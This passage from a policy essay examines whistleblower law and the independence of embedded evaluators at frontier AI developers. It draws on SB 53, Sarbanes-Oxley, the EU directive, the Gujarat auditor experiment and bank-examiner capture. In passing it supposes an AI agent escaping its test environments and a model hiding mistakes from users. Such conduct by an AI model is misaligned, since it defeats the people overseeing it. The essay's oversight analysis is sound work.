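| **Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806** | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud or violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, and people at the employer with power to investigate | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
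| **SEC Rule 21F-17** | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff | SEC can penalise whoever obstructs the report |
| **18 U.S.C. 1833(b)** | Any individual | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims |

#### California and the federal bill

SB 53 defines covered employees narrowly. The definition probably includes a safety researcher who learns of the unapproved Friday restart, but not a product engineer who overhears the same story at lunch.

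SB 53 protects disclosures about danger only where the risk reaches the law's catastrophic threshold, but it also protects reports that a developer violated its AI safety rules. An employee could therefore report the Friday restart as a breach of the developer's published framework even though nobody was hurt. This makes the protection somewhat broader than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they write that the law covers safety disclosures only where the risk reaches that threshold.

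Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, according to the official digest on CalMatters. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with these internal protections.

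If the employee reports to the attorney general instead, the report is exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security, according to the text published by AGORA.

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress with support from both parties. Its main advance is that employees wouldn't need to identify a broken law. They could report their employer's failure, or what they reasonably believe is a failure, to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. No contract could waive the protection or force employees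 into arbitration first.

Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

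#### Lawson and the employees of contractors

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars public companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protects a contractor's own employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so under a narrower reading nobody would have been protected for reporting fraud at the funds.

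The court ruled six to three that the contractors' employees were protected. The majority pointed out that Enron's outside accountants had also faced retaliation. An embedded evaluator is more like those accountants than like an employee of the developer, so *Lawson* is an encouraging precedent for her.

It has three limits, though. The developer must have securities registered with the SEC. Google's parent company and Meta do, but privately held developers generally don't. The report must also concern fraud or securities rules, so a report of an unsafe restart would qualify only if the company misled investors about it. Finally, it is uncertain whether METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, would count as a developer's "contractor". The majority declined to define the outer limits of that word.

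#### Agreements that cannot block a report

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too, and in 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, alleging that these discouraged staff from going to regulators.

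Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, a person isn't liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to her lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The statute doesn't expressly prevent a claim for breach of contract, and it provides no remedy for someone who loses her job over the disclosure.

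#### The EU directive

Since August 2026, the AI Act has applied the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for. It counts cancelling a service contract as retaliation. If a developer ended METR's contract because METR had reported a breach of the AI Act, the directive would come closer to helping METR than any of the US laws.

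But the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries. It probably protects a researcher in Dublin but not one who lives and works in San Francisco, even if she reports to the European Commission about a model on sale in Europe.

#### Proving the reason for a dismissal

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the objection and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case.

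SB 53, section 806 and the federal bill make retaliation easier to prove. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Under the EU directive, a court presumes retaliation once the employee shows that he made a report and then suffered harm, and the employer has to justify its decision. These rules don't help an employee who made the disclosure to a recipient the law doesn't list.

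### An employee answers an evaluator's question

Suppose an embedded evaluator asks a safety researcher at a developer in California about the Friday restart. The researcher tells her that nobody approved it and that a manager knew by Monday. The developer dismisses him for disclosing confidential information.

He is a covered employee under SB 53, and what he said suggests that the developer broke its published framework. SB 53 would have protected him if he had said the same thing to the attorney general, a federal authority, his manager or a covered colleague, but it doesn't protect him for telling the evaluator. Section 806 and the proposed federal act have the same gap, and Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC.

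The federal bill might protect employees who talk to an evaluator that the developer pays. It protects a disclosure to "another individual working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. A court might decide that an Apollo researcher, whose organisation OpenAI pays, works for OpenAI in this sense. The argument is much weaker for METR, which OpenAI doesn't pay. An employee could therefore be better protected when talking to the less financially independent evaluator, which Congress surely didn't intend.

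The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials "directly or indirectly", so a fired employee could argue that he told the evaluator so that she would pass the information to the state. This would be hard to maintain if he was only answering her question, and the immunity wouldn't get him his job back.

He could improve his position by reporting the restart to his manager or the attorney general before he speaks to the evaluator. If the developer then dismissed him, he could claim that the earlier report was the reason. The developer would respond that it dismissed him for talking to the evaluator, and might well be able to prove it.

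Korbak's difficulty is similar. He says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. If that was the reason, these US laws probably don't protect the communication. He would have to base any claim on the safety concerns he had raised inside the company, and show that they met a statute's definition of danger or lawbreaking. A disagreement about how to design models might not meet that definition.

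### An evaluator tells a regulator about a blocked finding

In this case the evaluator writes up the restart, the developer cuts the finding, calling it confidential, and she sends it to California's attorney general. In reprisal, her own employer could dismiss her, and the developer could sue her or end her organisation's access.

The law protects an evaluator most strongly against retaliation by her own employer. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, even if reporting it is part of their job. SB 53 gives her no further protection, because it covers only the frontier developer's own staff. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could also apply if the finding concerned fraud at a public company and her organisation counted as that company's contractor.

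A lawsuit by the developer is a bigger worry. Section 1833(b) would defeat a trade-secret claim if she disclosed the information in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of law, but the developer could still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting lawbreaking to the authorities, but she might have to spend a lot on lawyers before a judge ruled in her favor. If she sent the finding to the European Commission, Section 1833(b) wouldn't protect her either, because the Commission isn't a federal, state or local authority in the US.

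The US laws in the table give evaluators almost no protection against losing access. The federal bill defines an employer as whoever pays the individual for her work, which for a METR researcher is METR. A developer could therefore cancel METR's badges the day after reading about her report without breaking the bill's ban on retaliation. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked developers for protection from retaliation.

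An evaluator can have more protection when she finds that the developer made a false statement to its investors than when she finds that a model is dangerous. Suppose the developer told investors that no agent had ever left its test environments, and she has evidence that one did. She could take that evidence to the SEC, and the developer would break Rule 21F-17 if it threatened to enforce her confidentiality agreement.

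### An evaluator tells the press

If the evaluator gives the blocked finding to a newspaper, none of the US laws in the table protects her. They all protect disclosures only to the recipients they list, and journalists aren't among them.

In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that section 806 does not protect employees who leak information to the media. Boeing had dismissed two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's checks on its financial reporting controls. The court ruled for Boeing because Congress had protected only reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors.

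The EU directive protects a whistleblower who goes public if she has already reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are likely to fail because of the particular circumstances, such as a risk that someone will destroy the evidence.

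This seems a sensible compromise for AI as well. It gives officials a chance to act and the developer a chance to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but it doesn't let either keep the finding secret forever. The Right to Warn signatories asked for something similar, accepting that staff should try other routes before going public.

An evaluator with good publication rights would seldom need these protections. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it publish its findings and dispute Anthropic's cuts, so a METR researcher could tell a journalist that Anthropic had removed something important. She would need legal protection only if she revealed the removed text.

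### Adding evaluators to the list of recipients

A short amendment could protect employees who talk to independent evaluators by adding those evaluators to the people who may receive a protected disclosure. One objection is that anyone can claim to be an evaluator, so an employee could give secrets to a competitor's consultant and still claim protection.

The law could avoid this by covering only evaluators the developer has already admitted to its offices. The developer has vetted these people and bound them to secrecy, so it loses little if an employee tells them something extra. The protection needn't give evaluators a right to publish what they hear. California could later extend the protection to the auditors on its planned state register.

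Developers might respond to the protection by admitting fewer evaluators or approving fewer staff to talk to them. This is a drawback while access remains voluntary, and it may be a reason to combine the protection with a legal duty to admit evaluators.

A developer doesn't have to wait for legislation to protect employees who talk to evaluators. The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, and a report to that party counts as an internal report. A developer could appoint its embedded evaluators to this role and promise staff in writing that it won't discipline them for answering an evaluator's questions honestly. The promise should state which subjects remain off limits and which channels staff may use, including whether they may use Signal.

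## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

An evaluator who can read every file, publish without approval and defend herself against a lawsuit may still go easy on a developer that chose her, pays her or can replace her. She can feel this pressure without being threatened if she knows that her contract will end and that other organisations want it.

The developer's choice of evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Three evaluators might look at the same evidence and judge the risk low, moderate and high. A developer that knows their earlier work can hire the one who tends to judge risk low. The public then gets the mildest of the three opinions, though the evaluator holds it sincerely.

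Brundage and colleagues want evaluators' pay not to depend on their results, but consider this insufficient because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring her more work or access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, which experts have called a threat to independence, according to Reuters.

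### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

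But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the price of an audit was often too low to cover the measurements. Plants outside the reform that reported a payment gave their auditors about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system as a control group. The treatment had four parts:

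1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

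Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, whose auditors didn't expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit** | 29% | About 5% |
| **Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just under the limit** | 73% | 39% |
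| **Readings of airborne particles that back-checks put just under the limit** | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. For these particles, auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the treatment plants. The improvement therefore didn't come from the reform attracting more honest firms. This is probably the most useful result for AI, because it suggests honest reporting depends heavily on the terms an auditor works under.

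The treatment plants then cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations less than at the control plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for the worst violations. The estimated effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, so its size is less certain than its direction.

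### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much central payment would have achieved alone. They think the changes support one another. Back-checks give auditors only a weak incentive if plants can still hire whoever is most lenient, and random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. But reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

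An accuracy bonus would be hard to design for AI evaluators. A college can check a reading of a plant's waste water by measuring it again ten days later, but nobody can measure a "very low" risk of catastrophe. Back-checks could still work for factual findings. If an evaluator reports that each of a developer's 40 alarms had a written approval, a second team could recheck eight of them, the same 20% as in Gujarat. The second team would have a 69% chance of picking at least one wrongly cleared alarm if there were five, and a 20% chance if there were only one.

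Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms available in each year of the experiment. An audit visit there took about a day, whereas an embedded evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is costly to get to know a client. They also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that back-checkers could start colluding with auditors after the two years the study covered.

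The state had certified the auditors in the control group and limited their terms, but they still misreported. California's planned register of AI auditors and the licences in the federal FRONTIER Act could have the same weakness if developers can choose any registered or licensed auditor.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic justifies its comparison with bank examiners by noting that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The banks' experience shows what can go wrong even when a company neither picks nor pays its examiner.

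The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest US banks and has long kept staff on their premises. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's confidential report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to disagree with their own bosses. The search for consensus inside the New York Fed watered down their findings. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Regulators are "captured" when they adopt the interests or outlook of the companies they oversee. Beim recommended hiring examiners who weren't afraid to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

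The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 and assigned her to the team supervising Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed that Goldman had no policy, and she says they pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. In September 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in which a senior supervisor called one Goldman transaction "legal but shady" and colleagues worried about pushing the bank too hard. The New York Fed denied her allegations and said it had fired her solely for her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation. An appeals court agreed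 in 2015, so no court decided why she lost her job. The recordings are better evidence of a cautious culture than of a plan to protect Goldman.

Several reforms followed Beim's report and the recordings. The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and brought in more specialists. Authority over the largest banks shifted towards a committee led by the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, which put some distance between the people in the bank and the people making decisions. In November 2014 the Board began a review of whether its decision-makers were hearing about disagreements among examiners. In 2016 it extended an existing rule to more of its examiners, barring them for one year from joining a bank they had recently supervised.

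Nobody tested these reforms with a control group, so it is hard to tell how well they worked. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Fed's own review found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. But a different regional Fed supervised that bank, and supervisors can be too cautious for reasons other than capture.

The risk of capture may be greater in AI because the field is small and evaluators often know the safety staff they assess. The comparison suggests that changing who selects and pays the evaluator would be worthwhile, but that the evaluator's own employer also has to protect her when she disagrees.

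### Who pays the evaluators now

#### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator and is paying it directly, so the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justifies direct payment by the urgency of the work but says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

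The two companies do a lot of other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that they had formed a joint business group built around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

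Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, while its Faculty unit assesses whether Claude is safe. If Faculty found that Claude hid mistakes from its users, Accenture's consultants would have to explain this to clients they had encouraged to buy Claude. A joint business group on this scale seems hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with a developer.

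Unlike a small evaluator, Accenture could easily survive losing the evaluation work. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The deal is also non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But the main concern is Accenture's Claude consulting business, which could become worth far more than the evaluation contract.

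#### METR and its donors

METR is funded by donations. It recently received $71 million in commitments, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for its work inside Anthropic.

The Straits Times reported that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement doesn't fully address this concern because it doesn't mention investors. A donor who isn't an executive at a developer could still own a large stake in it and lose money after a harsh report. METR could address this concern by publishing what it can establish about its large donors' stakes in AI companies. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that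 any such ties haven't silenced it.

Developers gain little power over METR by giving it free use of their public models, because METR could pay the normal price instead. But unreleased models have no normal price, so METR would need the developer's permission to use them even if donors gave it more money.

#### Evaluators who own shares

Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in a developer, often because they used to work there. An evaluator with $2 million in Anthropic shares has a reason to hope that her report doesn't delay a launch. She may not be able to sell them, because former employees of private companies often can't do so at short notice.

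Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclose it. Lead auditors would also have to disclose indirect conflicts. They leave open how to treat shares held through an index fund. Anthropic's simpler rule is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is easier for readers to check, but it excludes more of the people who understand how developers train their models.

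### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on other business** | Fear of losing a larger contract | US auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit | Excludes large firms that could supply staff quickly |
| **Cooling-off period** | Hope of a job with the developer | Some Fed examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised | Discourages people who want to move between employers |
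| **Rotation** | Friendship and habit | The lead partner on a US company's audit must step aside after five years | Loses knowledge of the developer's systems |
| **Pooled levy** | Fear of losing the fee | US public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors | Developers may still choose the evaluator |
| **Assignment by a third party** | Search for a lenient evaluator; fear of replacement | Gujarat's treatment group | Needs several capable evaluators and a trusted body to assign them |
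| **Government staff** | Dependence on the developer's money and invitation | Bank examiners and nuclear resident inspectors | Shortage of skilled officials; political pressure |

Assignment and pooled payment work best together. If six developers each paid $10 million a year into a common fund for evaluations, but each could still decide which evaluator received its share, the evaluators would have the same reason to please the developers as before.

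A levy can also fail if companies can choose whom they pay. Before the financial crisis, US banks could switch between federal regulators that relied on fees from the banks they supervised. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and Congress later abolished that office. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, and developers shouldn't control the body that spends it.

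Rotation makes more sense for individuals than for organisations. METR could move one or two of its six people out of Anthropic each year and keep the team's knowledge. Replacing METR with another organisation would require months of learning, and the developer would probably want to choose the replacement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and a public register of evaluators' conflicts of interest. They also propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of US financial auditors. This body could examine the quality of AI evaluations and revoke an evaluator's credentials. It would be the nearest practical equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks.

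#### Government staff or government-chosen evaluators

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government should empower outside evaluators rather than place its own employees inside developers. He thinks the government lacks the necessary talent, and that expertise built up in one department could go to waste because several are fighting over who controls AI policy. He also argues that developers' staff already trust the outside evaluators and would probably stop talking if officials joined their chat channels, and he considers it too intrusive to put government officials inside private companies.

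Leicht would prefer a law but thinks the White House could start by telling developers that it expects them to admit evaluators. After an incident, an official could phone a developer and ask it to let a named organisation investigate. This would weaken the developer's control over who evaluates it, but an evaluator chosen this way might worry about annoying the White House. A statute with fixed terms of appointment would give evaluators more protection from both the developer and the White House.

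Leicht acknowledges that the trust he values is also a likely route to capture. He suggests rotating evaluators and adding more of them, and expects them to become more willing to confront developers once the government requires their presence. He still thinks the government would have to oversee the evaluators, which would take some of the expertise it now lacks.

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence that the government can revoke gives an evaluator something to lose by being lenient. The auditors in Gujarat faced the same risk, but they still misreported while the plants controlled their fees.

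### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

A rule that excluded everyone who owns shares in a developer, recently worked for one or does other business with one could leave the work to people who don't know what to look for. Leicht considers METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, the closest to a complete embedded evaluator, and thinks Apollo Research approaches that breadth while the others are far from able to do the whole job. An independent evaluator who can't recognise a dangerous training method may be worse than a conflicted one who can, because a clean report from the first would falsely reassure people.

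Some financial audit rules are almost impossible to meet in AI. Auditors commonly treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their revenue as a threat to their independence. Only six developers signed the White House Accord. Even if all six hired the same evaluator and paid it equally, each would supply nearly 17% of the evaluator's revenue, assuming it had no other income. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators may need to do other kinds of work as well.

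They also suggest ways to use people with conflicts of interest. A recent employee of a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question while someone without a stake leads the evaluation and signs the findings. A large professional firm could supply staff while a specialist nonprofit supplies the expertise. The evaluator would have to justify any departure from the usual rules and disclose it prominently.

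The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to phase in limits on their shareholdings and past employment, since these limits shrink an already small pool. It is a much weaker reason not to change who chooses and pays them, because the same evaluators could do the same work for a central fund. Even with only three capable organisations, a body outside the developers could assign them for fixed terms of several years and require a stated reason for removing one early. Anthropic already says it wants pooled funding, and it could contribute its share to an independently run fund as soon as one exists.
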